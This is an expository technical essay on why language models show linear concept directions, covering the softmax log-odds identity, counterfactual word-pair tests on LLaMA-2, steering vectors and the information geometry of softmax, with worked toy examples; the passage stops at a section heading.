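# Softmax log-odds and hidden-concept models as explanations of linear concept directions in language models

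## How a language model turns a vector into next-token probabilities

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. To get these probabilities, the model first computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers, from the text. Researchers often find that a concept a person would recognise, such as grammatical gender or the language of a passage, corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. These directions form during training without anyone designing them. One family of explanations for them starts from the model's last step, where a short formula converts a vector into probabilities.

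### From the text to the final vector

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses the example text "The ruler of a kingdom is a". A language model cuts this text into tokens, here roughly one per word. It looks up a learned vector for each token and, in the simplest designs, adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the text. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) gives example sizes of 768 numbers per vector and 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

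The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture for large language models in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, each layer has two parts. The attention part lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. It is the only component that moves anything between positions, as the summary in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The second part, a feed-forward network, works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update on. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as a plain sum:

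h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed this view of the architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and most work on language model internals now uses it. The update from an intermediate layer, meaning any layer before the last, stays in the sum through the last layer. It also affects the sum indirectly, because later layers compute their own updates from the stream.

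After the last layer, the model applies a final normalisation. The common form subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. Only the vector at the last position is used to predict the next token. We write x for the text so far and f(x) for that vector after normalisation, and call f(x) the final context vector. Anything the model has computed about kingdoms and rulers can affect the next token only through the few hundred or few thousand numbers in f(x).

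### From the final vector to probabilities

The output layer holds one learned vector for each token y in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector g(y). (Some models save memory by using the same vectors here as at the input.) To score a token, the model takes the dot product f(x)·g(y), which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. This score is the token's logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so one operation remains. The softmax raises e to the power of every logit, which makes all the scores positive, and divides each by their total, which makes them sum to one:

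p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over every token y′ in the vocabulary. When a model generates text, its operator can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature to make the choice of token more or less random. A temperature of 1, the usual value, changes nothing, and what follows leaves temperature out.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), who use the same notation in *All or None*, note that transformers of the kind described here fit the formula. So does any other model that ends in a softmax over dot products, because the rest of the network is contained in f and the formula doesn't depend on how f works. An argument that needs only the softmax would therefore cover all these models, which is much of the appeal of starting from the last step. Jiang and colleagues take their own results to show that linear structure is not specific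 to an architecture.

### Log-odds

A single probability is awkward to analyse, because it depends through Z(x) on every token in the vocabulary. Comparisons between two tokens are much simpler. Take the logarithm of the formula for a token y1 and again for a token y0:

log p(y1|x) = f(x)·g(y1) − log Z(x)

log p(y0|x) = f(x)·g(y0) − log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the text but not on the token, so the same term stands in both lines. Subtract the second from the first and it drops out:

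log [p(y1|x) / p(y0|x)] = f(x)·(g(y1) − g(y0))

The left side is the log-odds of y1 against y0. At zero the two tokens are equally likely, and each unit above zero multiplies the odds in favour of y1 by e, about 2.72. The right side is linear in the final context vector. The equation holds exactly for every text and every pair of tokens.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the final context vector for "The ruler of a kingdom is a" is f(x) = (2, 1).

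| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 1) | 5 | 148.4 | 0.880 |
| queen | (2, −1) | 3 | 20.1 | 0.119 |
| tractor | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The difference g(queen) − g(king) is (0, −2). Its dot product with (2, 1) is −2, so the odds of "queen" against "king" are e^(−2), or about 0.135, which matches 0.119 divided by 0.880. If we add a fourth token, "monarch", with the vector (2, 0), its logit is 4 and Z(x) grows by about a third. The probability of "king" falls from 0.880 to 0.665 and that of "queen" from 0.119 to 0.090, but the ratio of "queen" to "king" is still 0.135.

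The difference vector (0, −2) has a zero in its first coordinate, so the odds between "king" and "queen" depend only on the second coordinate of f(x). A text with the vector (7, 1) would give the same odds. At (2, 0) the two words are equally likely, and at (2, −1) "queen" is favored by the same odds as "king" was before. In this toy model, the vertical axis can be called a gender direction, at least for this pair of words.

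Adding the same vector b to every unembedding vector changes all the logits for a given text by the same amount, f(x)·b, which the softmax cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between unembedding vectors, not on the position of any single one. This is why the arguments about concept directions on the output side are about differences.

### Training

Training sets the numbers in f and g. The model predicts each token in a passage of real text from the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With the three-token vocabulary above, the loss is 0.13 if the passage continues with "king" and 2.13 if it continues with "queen". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model in many small steps, raises the logit of the token that occurred and lowers the others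 in proportion to their probabilities. Over a large body of text, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given context.

The loss depends on the vectors only through the probabilities. It has no term for gender or French, and none that rewards placing vectors on a straight line. If directions for such concepts appear, they must come from regularities in the text, the form of the softmax, the way gradient descent searches, or some combination of these.

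### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions. The idea is older than the term's popularity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper on toy models of neural networks with popularizing the term. The survey's Google Scholar counts from December 2025 support this, with 2 new papers using the term in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

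Researchers who use the linear representation hypothesis have not agreed on what it claims. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, on which some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong version, on which all or nearly all are. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong version, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. It is hard to see what would refute the weak version, because any feature that fails to be linear can be counted among those that "some" leaves out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

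The claim is also several claims because "linear" can mean different things, and this distinction matters more here than the first. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three senses of the word in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays fixed, and specify it with counterfactual pairs such as "king" and "queen", or "king" and its French translation "roi". They tested all three senses on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an openly released model from Meta.

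In the first sense, the differences within counterfactual pairs share a direction. The vector g(queen) − g(king) should be parallel to g(woman) − g(man), and to the difference for any other pair that differs only in gender. For each of 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and translation between languages, Park and colleagues averaged the differences of all pairs but one and measured how closely the remaining pair's difference aligned with the average. The pairs aligned much better than random pairs of words for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Doing better than random pairs is a fairly modest standard, and the differences only tend to point the same way rather than being exactly parallel. The same sense applies to whole texts, using the differences between their final context vectors, for instance those of "She is the" and "He is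 the".

A concept can also be linear in the sense that a linear probe can detect it. A linear probe is a classifier that takes the dot product of a vector with one fixed direction. To test this, Park and colleagues computed a French-to-Spanish direction from pairs of words, then took its dot product with the final context vectors of random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The results were mostly negative for the French passages and mostly positive for the Spanish ones, even though none of these passages were used to compute the direction. The male-to-female direction did not separate the two languages.

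The remaining sense concerns steering, where adding a vector to the model's internal state changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. LLaMA-2 ranks "king" first and "queen" fourth as the next word after "Long live the". Park and colleagues added increasing amounts of a male-to-female vector to the final context vector. At the largest amount they tried, "queen" ranked first, with "lady", "woman" and "women" below it, and "king" was no longer in the top five.

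A direction that fits one of these senses may not fit the others. If the French texts in a collection were mostly about men, a probe trained on that collection to detect gender could partly detect French, and would still score well. Park and colleagues raise this case as a reason to prefer directions taken from word pairs.

If every gender pair differs along one direction u, then g(queen) − g(king) = αu for some positive number α, and the same holds for the other pairs with their own values of α. By the log-odds identity, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then α f(x)·u, so projecting f(x) onto u shows which word the model favors within every pair. The identity does not explain why the pairs share a direction, which is assumed here.

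The toy model shows that the softmax alone does not guarantee that premise. If we add the words "man" and "woman", with g(woman) − g(man) = (−1, 0), the dot product with (2, 1) is again −2, so in this context "man" leads "woman" by as much as "king" leads "queen". But the two differences are at right angles, and at (2, −1) "queen" would overtake "king" while "man" kept its lead. This would be an odd model of English, but the softmax permits it, and the log-odds identity holds for it just as it does for an untrained model with random weights. So if different word pairs share a direction, part of the reason must lie outside the formula, for example in a regularity of language by which a change of gender shifts the odds equally for every pair.

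The other difficulty is that the formula involves only f(x) and g(y), so it does not by itself explain why concepts should lie along directions in earlier layers. Much of the research on concept directions studies the residual stream many layers before f(x). Lee and colleagues observe that the theoretical results cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lombardo and colleagues tried to read the final prediction from the intermediate layers of two models with 32 billion parameters each. With a learned linear correction for each layer, the token that the model finally predicted already ranked first about 20 per cent of the time at the first layer, out of a vocabulary of around 100,000. When they applied the output layer without the correction, they recovered almost nothing until the final part of the network. Information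 about the next token is therefore present early on, but in different coordinates from f(x), so the unembedding vectors cannot pick it out directly.

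## What the softmax implies about concept directions

In a softmax model, the log-odds between any two tokens vary along a direction given by the difference between their unembedding vectors. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens, which makes about 512 million pairs. "King" and "queen" have such a direction, but so do "tractor" and "of", or any two meaningless fragments of words. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are linear in f(x) because of the softmax formula, so finding this linearity is not evidence about gender.

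In this model f(x) has 4,096 coordinates, so at most 4,096 of the differences can be linearly independent, and the log-odds of every other pair are a fixed combination of the log-odds of those pairs. This limit does not force the pairs to share a direction, since even a plane contains infinitely many directions. They are also unlikely to share one by chance. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions it is usually within about 0.03 of zero. If many gender pairs line up, their alignment is a result of the probabilities this particular model has learned.

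### When two pairs share a direction

Marconato and colleagues prove a lemma that translates parallel differences into a statement about probabilities. Take four tokens, say y0 = "king", y1 = "queen", y2 = "man" and y3 = "woman", and write a for g(y1) − g(y0) and b for g(y3) − g(y2). The lemma is that a and b are parallel, within the part of the space that affects predictions, if and only if there is one number β, not zero, such that for every text x

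log [p(y1|x) / p(y0|x)] = β log [p(y3|x) / p(y2|x)]

By the log-odds identity, the left side is f(x)·a and the right side is β f(x)·b. The equation therefore holds for every text exactly when f(x)·(a − βb) is always 0, that is, when a − βb is orthogonal to every final context vector the model can produce. If those vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so a = βb and the differences are parallel. Conversely, if a = βb, the log-odds are proportional.

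The lemma needs its qualification because a − βb can have a component orthogonal to every f(x) if the final context vectors do not span the space. Marconato and colleagues define the relevant subspace, N, with two projections. P_F projects onto the span of all final context vectors, and P_G projects onto the span of all differences between unembedding vectors. N contains the vectors orthogonal to every vector that P_G followed by P_F sends to zero. Since a − βb lies in the span of the unembedding differences, P_G leaves it unchanged, and P_F sends it to zero exactly when it is orthogonal to every f(x). So the log-odds are proportional exactly when a and βb have the same projection onto N.

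The qualification can make a large difference. Suppose the third coordinate of every final context vector is zero, and let a = (0, −2, 5) and b = (0, −1, −3). The third coordinate then never contributes to a dot product with a context vector, so the "queen"–"king" log-odds are always exactly twice the "woman"–"man" log-odds, even though a and b point in broadly opposite directions (their cosine is −0.76).

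The earlier toy model, in which g(queen) − g(king) is (0, −2), can illustrate both outcomes. In version A, g(woman) − g(man) is (0, −1). In version B, it is (−0.5, −1).

| f(x) | "queen" against "king" | "woman" against "man", version A | "woman" against "man", version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In version A, the royal log-odds are twice the ordinary ones in every row, and would be for any other vector placed in the left column, so β is 2. This means the odds of "queen" against "king" are the square of the odds of "woman" against "man" (in the top row, 0.135 is the square of 0.368). In version B, no value of β works. The royal log-odds equal the ordinary ones in the top row but are four times as large in the bottom row, and in the middle row the odds of "queen" against "king" are 7.4 to 1 while "man" and "woman"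 are equally likely. Yet the two differences in version B have a cosine of 0.89, which an experimenter would probably count as close alignment.

Proportional log-odds are a strong condition for real text to meet. If one log-odds is zero, the other must be too, so "queen" and "king" have to be equally likely in exactly the texts where "woman" and "man" are equally likely. A constant offset breaks proportionality. If "king" were more common than "queen" in all sorts of writing, so that the log-odds of "queen" over "king" were always β times those of "woman" over "man", minus 1, the vector differences would not be parallel as long as the odds varied at all.

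The odds for the two pairs also fail to move together in some contexts. After "The most powerful piece on a chessboard is the", "queen" should be far likelier than "king", but there is no reason for "woman" to be likelier than "man". A model with exactly parallel differences must still raise the odds of "woman" against "man" there. This error hardly affects the training loss, because both words are very unlikely in that position. Training therefore leaves a model some freedom to keep pairs parallel despite small errors, but does not reward it for doing so.

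The lemma is an equivalence, so it does not explain why either side is true. It turns a question about geometry into a question about why the odds of different word pairs move together. Marconato and colleagues point out that the differences between strings of random characters could also be parallel. For the meaningful cases, they think the symmetry in the probabilities likely reflects regularities in human-written text.

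### Concepts as sets of word pairs

Park and colleagues build their definition of a concept on pairs of this kind. A concept W is a hidden variable that is influenced by the text so far and influences the next token. They restrict W to two values and order them, so male-to-female is the reverse of female-to-male. They write its counterfactual pairs as (Y(0), Y(1)), with the male word first for gender. They also assume that the token alone determines the value of W, so "king" always means male.

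Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and English-to-French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable because they cannot vary independently.

A concept then has an unembedding representation u if g(Y(1)) − g(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of u for each of its pairs. This differs from the parallelism in the lemma because the multiple must be positive, whereas β may be negative, and the differences must be parallel in the whole space rather than only within N.

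The measurement theorem extends the result already derived for gender to any such concept. If the next token is one of the two in a given pair, the log-odds of Y(1) are α f(x)·u, where α is a positive number that depends on the pair but not on the text.

The theorem covers one pair of words at a time, so it does not establish that the probability of a concept is linear on the log-odds scale. Suppose each gendered word belongs to exactly one pair. The odds that the next gendered word is female are then an average of exp(α f(x)·u) over the pairs, weighted by how likely each male word is among the male words. If α is 2 for "king" and "queen" and 1 for "man" and "woman", and f(x)·u is 1, the odds within the pairs are 7.4 and 2.7. The overall odds lie between these values, and are closer to 7.4 in contexts where "king" is more likely than "man". With unequal values of α, the overall log-odds are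 in general not linear in f(x). The sign of f(x)·u still indicates which gender is more likely, because a positive value favors the female word in every pair.

### Changing a concept without changing the others

To steer a model, Park and colleagues need a direction in the space of final context vectors. They consider pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", with vectors f0 and f1. The second text should make the female value more probable without affecting separable concepts such as language and capitalisation, whose probabilities given the next word's gender should be the same for both texts. A vector v is the embedding representation of gender if f1 − f0 is a positive multiple of v for all such pairs.

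From this they derive that v·u is positive when u is the gender direction, and that v has zero dot product with the direction of every separable concept. The intervention theorem follows by replacing f(x) with f(x) + cv. The log-odds of a gender pair become α f(x)·u + αc v·u, which grows with c. For a pair that differs only in language, the added term is zero.

This theorem requires more assumptions than the measurement theorem. Gender and every concept that should stay fixed when gender changes must each have a shared direction on the output side. The context vectors of texts that differ only in gender must also have parallel differences, and at least one suitable pair of context vectors must exist, because the proof starts from such a pair. A suitable pair may not exist if the space has too few dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives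 a counterexample with three independent concepts in two dimensions. If the two concepts that should stay fixed have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only v at right angles to both is the zero vector, which has no effect when added.

Park and colleagues also prove a converse, that a vector with the right dot products must be the embedding representation. The proof requires enough separable concepts that their directions and the gender direction form a basis of the space. In LLaMA-2, that would take 4,095 concepts besides gender.

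### How much the theorems prove

If we assume the shared directions, the measurement theorem follows from a single substitution. Neither proof uses the training data, the loss or gradient descent. A model with random weights and a few unembedding vectors set parallel by hand would satisfy the measurement theorem exactly. The theorems therefore cannot explain why language models have concept directions, and Park and colleagues present them as clarifying the hypothesis and connecting its different senses.

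That connection has testable consequences. If the shared direction exists, a direction computed from a list of words, without running the model on any text, must also predict the model's choice between the two words in running text. The vector u for reading a concept is also, in general, different from the vector v for changing it, because v must be at right angles to other concepts and u need not be.

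Later theory has tended to start from this framework. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) defines an attribute's direction as one that raises the attribute's probability when added to any context vector and leaves separable attributes unchanged. This definition adopts the intervention theorem's conclusion. Xiong counts an object as having an attribute when its vector projects far enough onto the attribute's direction, and proves that the resulting concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a closest common generalisation and a closest common specialisation. But any yes-or-no table of objects and attributes yields such a lattice, including a random one, so the theorem's interest again depends on the premise that the directions are meaningful. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) tries to explain more, tracing word-pair directions,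 probes and steering vectors to a single matrix in a model with hidden concepts.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that the definition covers only binary concepts that can be contrasted by a pair of single tokens. Truthfulness, for example, has no such pairs. The paper also objects that one pair can stand for several concepts, and this is true of some pairs that Park and colleagues used. Their sample pair for English to French is "April" and "avril", and for French to German it is "ami" and "Freund". Both pairs differ in capitalisation as well as language. Averaging over many pairs dilutes the effect of the capital letter in "April", but German capitalises every noun, so the capitalisation difference remains in the French-to-German average.

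### The test on LLaMA-2

Whether real models satisfy the premise is an empirical question. Park and colleagues tested the premise on 27 concepts, using 641 word pairs in all.

| Kind of concept | Concepts, with the number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Verb forms | base to third person (32), base to -ing (31), base to past (47), -ing to third person (27), -ing to past (34), third person to past (29) |
| Word formation | verb to -able (6), verb to -er (14), verb to -tion (8), verb to -ment (11), adjective to un- (5), adjective to -ly (18) |
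| Other changes of form | noun to plural (63), adjective to comparative (19), adjective to superlative (9), pronoun to possessive (4), lower to upper case (34) |
| Meaning and frequency | small to big (20), thing to color (21), thing to part (13), country to capital (15), male to female (11), frequent to infrequent (32) |
| Language | English to French (46), French to German (35), French to Spanish (35), German to Spanish (22) |

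Most of the pairs come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of word relations. ChatGPT-4 generated the pairs for eight of the concepts, including all the translations. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary, which excluded "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". Some of the accepted tokens also begin other words, as the French "est" begins "estuary" and "estrange", and Park and colleagues say that such overlaps add a lot of noise.

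Seventeen of the 27 concepts concern the form of a word, so this is mostly a test of grammar. The concepts are also not 27 independent trials, because the six verb concepts are the six possible contrasts between four forms. For example, the difference between "adding" and "adds" follows from how each differs from "add".

Leaving each pair out of the average it is compared with matters for the small sets. The average of four equally long vectors at right angles to one another has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, so without this step the four pronoun pairs would have looked well aligned even if they had nothing in common. As a baseline, Park and colleagues projected the differences of 100,000 random word pairs onto the same directions. They present the comparison as histograms, in which 26 of the 27 concepts stood out from the random pairs, and set no threshold that a concept has to pass.

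Pairs can stand out in this way even when their differences are far from parallel. Park and colleagues measure the projections in a rescaled space where word vectors vary equally in every direction. The earlier figure for random directions therefore roughly applies, and a typical random pair has a cosine of magnitude about 0.016. If all the pairs of a concept had a cosine of 0.2 with their common direction, that would be about 13 times the magnitude for a typical random pair, but the common direction would account for only 4 per cent of the squared length of each difference.

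If a pair's difference is αu + r, where u is the shared direction and r is the remainder that the pair does not share with the others, its log-odds are α f(x)·u + f(x)·r. The measurement theorem covers the case where r is zero. Otherwise, the shared direction predicts the log-odds only in texts where f(x)·r is small, which it would not be in the chess example.

The test on Wikipedia passages is more direct evidence because it involves f(x). Park and colleagues used 218 French and 214 Spanish passages, each ending just before a word from a translation pair such as "musique" and "música", and found that a French-to-Spanish direction computed from words separated the two languages. This suggests that the remainders do not obscure the shared direction, at least for a contrast as strong as that between two languages.

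Park and colleagues' steering experiment adds less than it seems to. They took 15 prompts from ChatGPT-4 for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king", and added the male-to-female vector v to f(x). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose while those of "King" against "king" stayed the same, as the intervention theorem predicts. But adding a multiple cv to f(x) changes the log-odds of any pair by c v·(g(y1) − g(y0)), which doesn't depend on the prompt, so all 15 prompts must give the same change. They also computed v by applying a fixed linear map to the averaged word differences. The change in the "queen"–"king" log-odds is therefore, up to scale, the projection of that pair's difference onto the gender direction. The test of shared directions measures the same projection for each pair, except that it leaves the pair out of the average.

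### The relation that failed

The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". A shortage of data probably does not explain the failure, because this concept had 13 pairs and the possessive pronouns succeeded with four. By the lemma, the failure means that the odds of "seats" against "bus" do not rise and fall with the odds of other parts against their wholes. This is unsurprising, because a text in which "seats" is likely may be about theatres or elections, and swapping "bus" for "seats" changes much more than one factor.

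The same could be said of "ant" and "black", the sample pair for "thing to color", yet that concept passed the test. One possible reason is that color words are usually adjectives and the things are nouns. A context where an adjective fits makes the color word more likely relative to the noun in every pair, so the common direction could be largely grammatical. The test can show that a set of pairs shares a direction, but not that the direction represents the labeled concept.

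### Newer models

Park and colleagues posted these results in November 2023 and published them at a machine learning conference in 2024. They also used a small Gemma model from Google to study a separate question, the angles between different concepts. In the evidence table in Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey, both entries for gender, translation and word forms at the last layer come from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Lee and colleagues warn that a result found in one model may not hold in another with different data or architecture.

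Park's *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025) is the closest follow-up on newer models. It extends the definition to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal, and estimates vectors for more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3. This supports a related claim but does not repeat the test of counterfactual pairs. That test needs only a model's unembedding vectors and a list of words, so it can be repeated on any openly released model. The list would need some changes for each model, because a word that is one token in LLaMA-2 may be two in another.

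## What adding a concept vector does to the probabilities

The intervention theorem concerns log-odds, but a model chooses its next token by probability, and the same change in log-odds can make a large difference to a probability or almost none. To see what steering at the last layer does to every token at once, let v be the steering vector and α its strength. After we add αv to f(x), the logit of a token y is f(x)·g(y) + α v·g(y). The softmax raises e to this sum, which multiplies the old value exp(f(x)·g(y)) by exp(α v·g(y)). The new probability of y is therefore

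p(y|x) exp(α v·g(y)) / S

where S is the sum of p(y′|x) exp(α v·g(y′)) over every token y′. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting, so we can call v·g(y) the tilt of y. The tilt depends on the token and the steering vector but not on the text. Only S differs from one context to another.

People often build v by averaging the context vectors of texts that show a concept and subtracting the average for texts that do not. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that a token's tilt is then its average log-probability after the texts that show the concept minus its average log-probability after those that do not, up to a constant shared by all tokens. The proof assumes a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, but the same algebra works for any softmax model if we use the model's own probabilities.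 Steering with such a vector therefore favors tokens that were more likely after the concept texts, including tokens unrelated to the concept that happened to suit those texts.

### The same shift from different starting points

Adding the concept vector v, scaled by α, shifts the log-odds of token y1 over token y0 by α v·(g(y1) − g(y0)), whatever the text, as in the LLaMA-2 steering experiment. If y1 and y0 share all the probability, a shift of 1 multiplies the odds of y1 by e, or about 2.7.

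| Probability of y1 before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | +0.017 |
| 0.10 | 0.232 | +0.132 |
| 0.50 | 0.731 | +0.231 |
| 0.90 | 0.961 | +0.061 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | +0.006 |

The change from 0.50 is about 37 times the change from 0.99. If we raise one token's logit by a small amount ε, its probability p rises by about ε p(1 − p), and the probability p′ of each other token falls by about ε p p′. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero at 0 and 1. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) derives the products p(1 − p) and p p′ as the entries of the softmax's Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how sensitive a distribution is to its parameters.

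The probability of y1 plotted against α is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports the same shape for how often steered models behave like a given persona. It interprets the constant shift in log-odds as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept, with the evidence in the text adding to that prior as before.

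### Tokens outside the pair

Real vocabularies have more than two tokens, and steering changes the probabilities of the others too. Our toy vocabulary now has "king" (2, 1), "queen" (2, −1), "monarch" (2, 0) and a new token, "lady" (1, −2). The context vector is again (2, 1). Steering with v = (0, −1), the male-to-female direction, gives tilts of −1 for "king", 1 for "queen", 0 for "monarch" and 2 for "lady".

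| α | "king" | "queen" | "monarch" | "lady" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.662 | 0.090 | 0.244 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.063 | 0.464 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.879 |

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rise by exactly 2 with each unit of α, as the intervention theorem implies. But the probability of "monarch", which is gender-neutral and whose logit never changes, rises by a third and then falls almost to zero. The probability of "queen" peaks between α = 2 and α = 3, then falls as probability shifts to "lady", which was very unlikely in this sentence at α = 0.

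As α grows, p(y|x) changes at a rate equal to p(y|x) times the difference between y's tilt and the average tilt under the current probabilities. The average starts at −0.56 because "king" has most of the probability, so "monarch", with a tilt of 0, is above average and gains. The average keeps rising, at a rate equal to the variance of the tilts, so each token gains only until the average passes its tilt, and then loses. Only the tokens with the highest tilt keep gaining, and their total probability approaches 1.

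Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this rise and fall in their simplified model and looked for it in eleven language models, mostly steering at a middle layer. Most of the tokens they tracked for concepts such as "evil" did peak and fall, while a few rose throughout. They also had another model judge whether sampled completions showed the concept. The share judged to show it mostly followed an S-shaped curve in α, but for some layers and strengths a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text degenerated.

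### Two sets of coordinates for one distribution

The softmax formula makes the model's possible next-token distributions an exponential family. In such a family the log-probabilities are linear in a set of parameters, here the coordinates of f(x), apart from a normalising term, here log Z. Every exponential family also has a second set of coordinates. For a softmax model these are the probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors,

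φ(f) = Σ p(y|x) g(y)

with the sum over all tokens. If we differentiate log Z with respect to f, we get exactly this average. As long as the differences between unembedding vectors span the space, each f gives a different φ, so either vector identifies the distribution.

Unlike f, which can be any vector, φ always lies inside the region enclosed by the unembedding vectors, because it is an average of them. If an amount δ of probability moves from "king" to "queen" and every other token's probability stays the same, φ changes by δ(g(queen) − g(king)).

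A toy example with three tokens shows that a path that is straight in one set of coordinates can be curved in the other. Let "king" have the vector (1, 1), "queen" (1, −1) and "monarch" (0, 0). The first coordinate of φ is then the total probability of "king" and "queen", and the second is the probability of "king" minus that of "queen". We start from a context that favors "king" and move to one where the probabilities of "king" and "queen" are swapped.

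| | "king" | "queen" | "monarch" | f | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | (−0.20, 0.90) | (0.70, 0.50) |
| Halfway, straight in f | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | (−0.20, 0) | (0.62, 0) |
| Halfway, straight in φ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.15, 0) | (0.70, 0) |
| End | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | (−0.20, −0.90) | (0.70, −0.50) |

The straight line in φ bulges to the right when drawn in f, and the straight line in f bulges to the left when drawn in φ. The probability of "monarch" stays at 0.30 along the line in φ, but along the line in f it rises to 0.38 and then returns to 0.30. If we extend both lines until "queen" has 99.99 per cent of the pair's probability, "monarch" falls to 0.012 along the line in f and is still at 0.30 along the line in φ.

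*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of line in real models. It shares three authors with the 2023 paper that reported the LLaMA-2 tests. Halfway along a line in f, the model favors outputs that suit both endpoints. Between a context where "Paris" is likely and one where "Berlin" is likely, both cities lose probability to words like "the" and "called". In MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images through a softmax, the model strongly favors a picture of a black-and-white dog at the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog". Halfway along a line in φ, the outputs that were likely at either endpoint remain likely.

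Park and colleagues describe the line in φ as a linear mixture of the two distributions. This is exact in the three-token toy example, but a language model with 262,000 tokens and a few thousand coordinates usually cannot produce the mixture. It produces the closest distribution the softmax allows, which is the one with the same average unembedding vector as the mixture.

### Why information geometry

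"Closest" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log [p(y)/q(y)] over tokens drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Park and colleagues argue that two context vectors should count as close if the model does nearly the same thing with them, and that ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance does not measure this. A step of a given length in f may change the prediction completely, or not at all if it is orthogonal to all the unembedding differences. For softmax distributions the KL divergence from f to f′ is

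log Z(f′) − log Z(f) − φ(f)·(f′ − f)

which is the height of the curved surface log Z above its tangent plane at f, measured at f′. Mathematicians call a divergence of this form a Bregman divergence, and the study of distributions through such structures information geometry.

For a small step αv, the divergence is approximately α²/2 times the variance of the tilts v·g(y). This variance depends on the current probabilities, so the same step can produce different divergences in different contexts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the same expression, averaged over contexts, for the increase in the training loss of a perfectly trained model. The increase has no linear term in α, so a very small step raises the loss very little, but any step that changes the probabilities raises it.

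The case for KL divergence assumes that next-token predictions are what matter. Someone who cared about a whole generated paragraph might want a different measure. But Euclidean distance is hard to defend as the alternative, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every context vector and halve it in every unembedding vector. All dot products, and so all predictions, stay the same. A probe with direction (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. Adding the new probe to the context vector moves it by (0.25, 1) in the old units, while adding the original probe moved it by (1, 1). So adding the probe steers the two models differently, even though they make identical predictions.

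Park and colleagues call this a type mismatch. A probe is a rule for reading f, so it belongs with the unembedding vectors and φ. The mismatch affects probes used as steering vectors, but not a difference between two average context vectors, which changes units along with f.

### Dual steering

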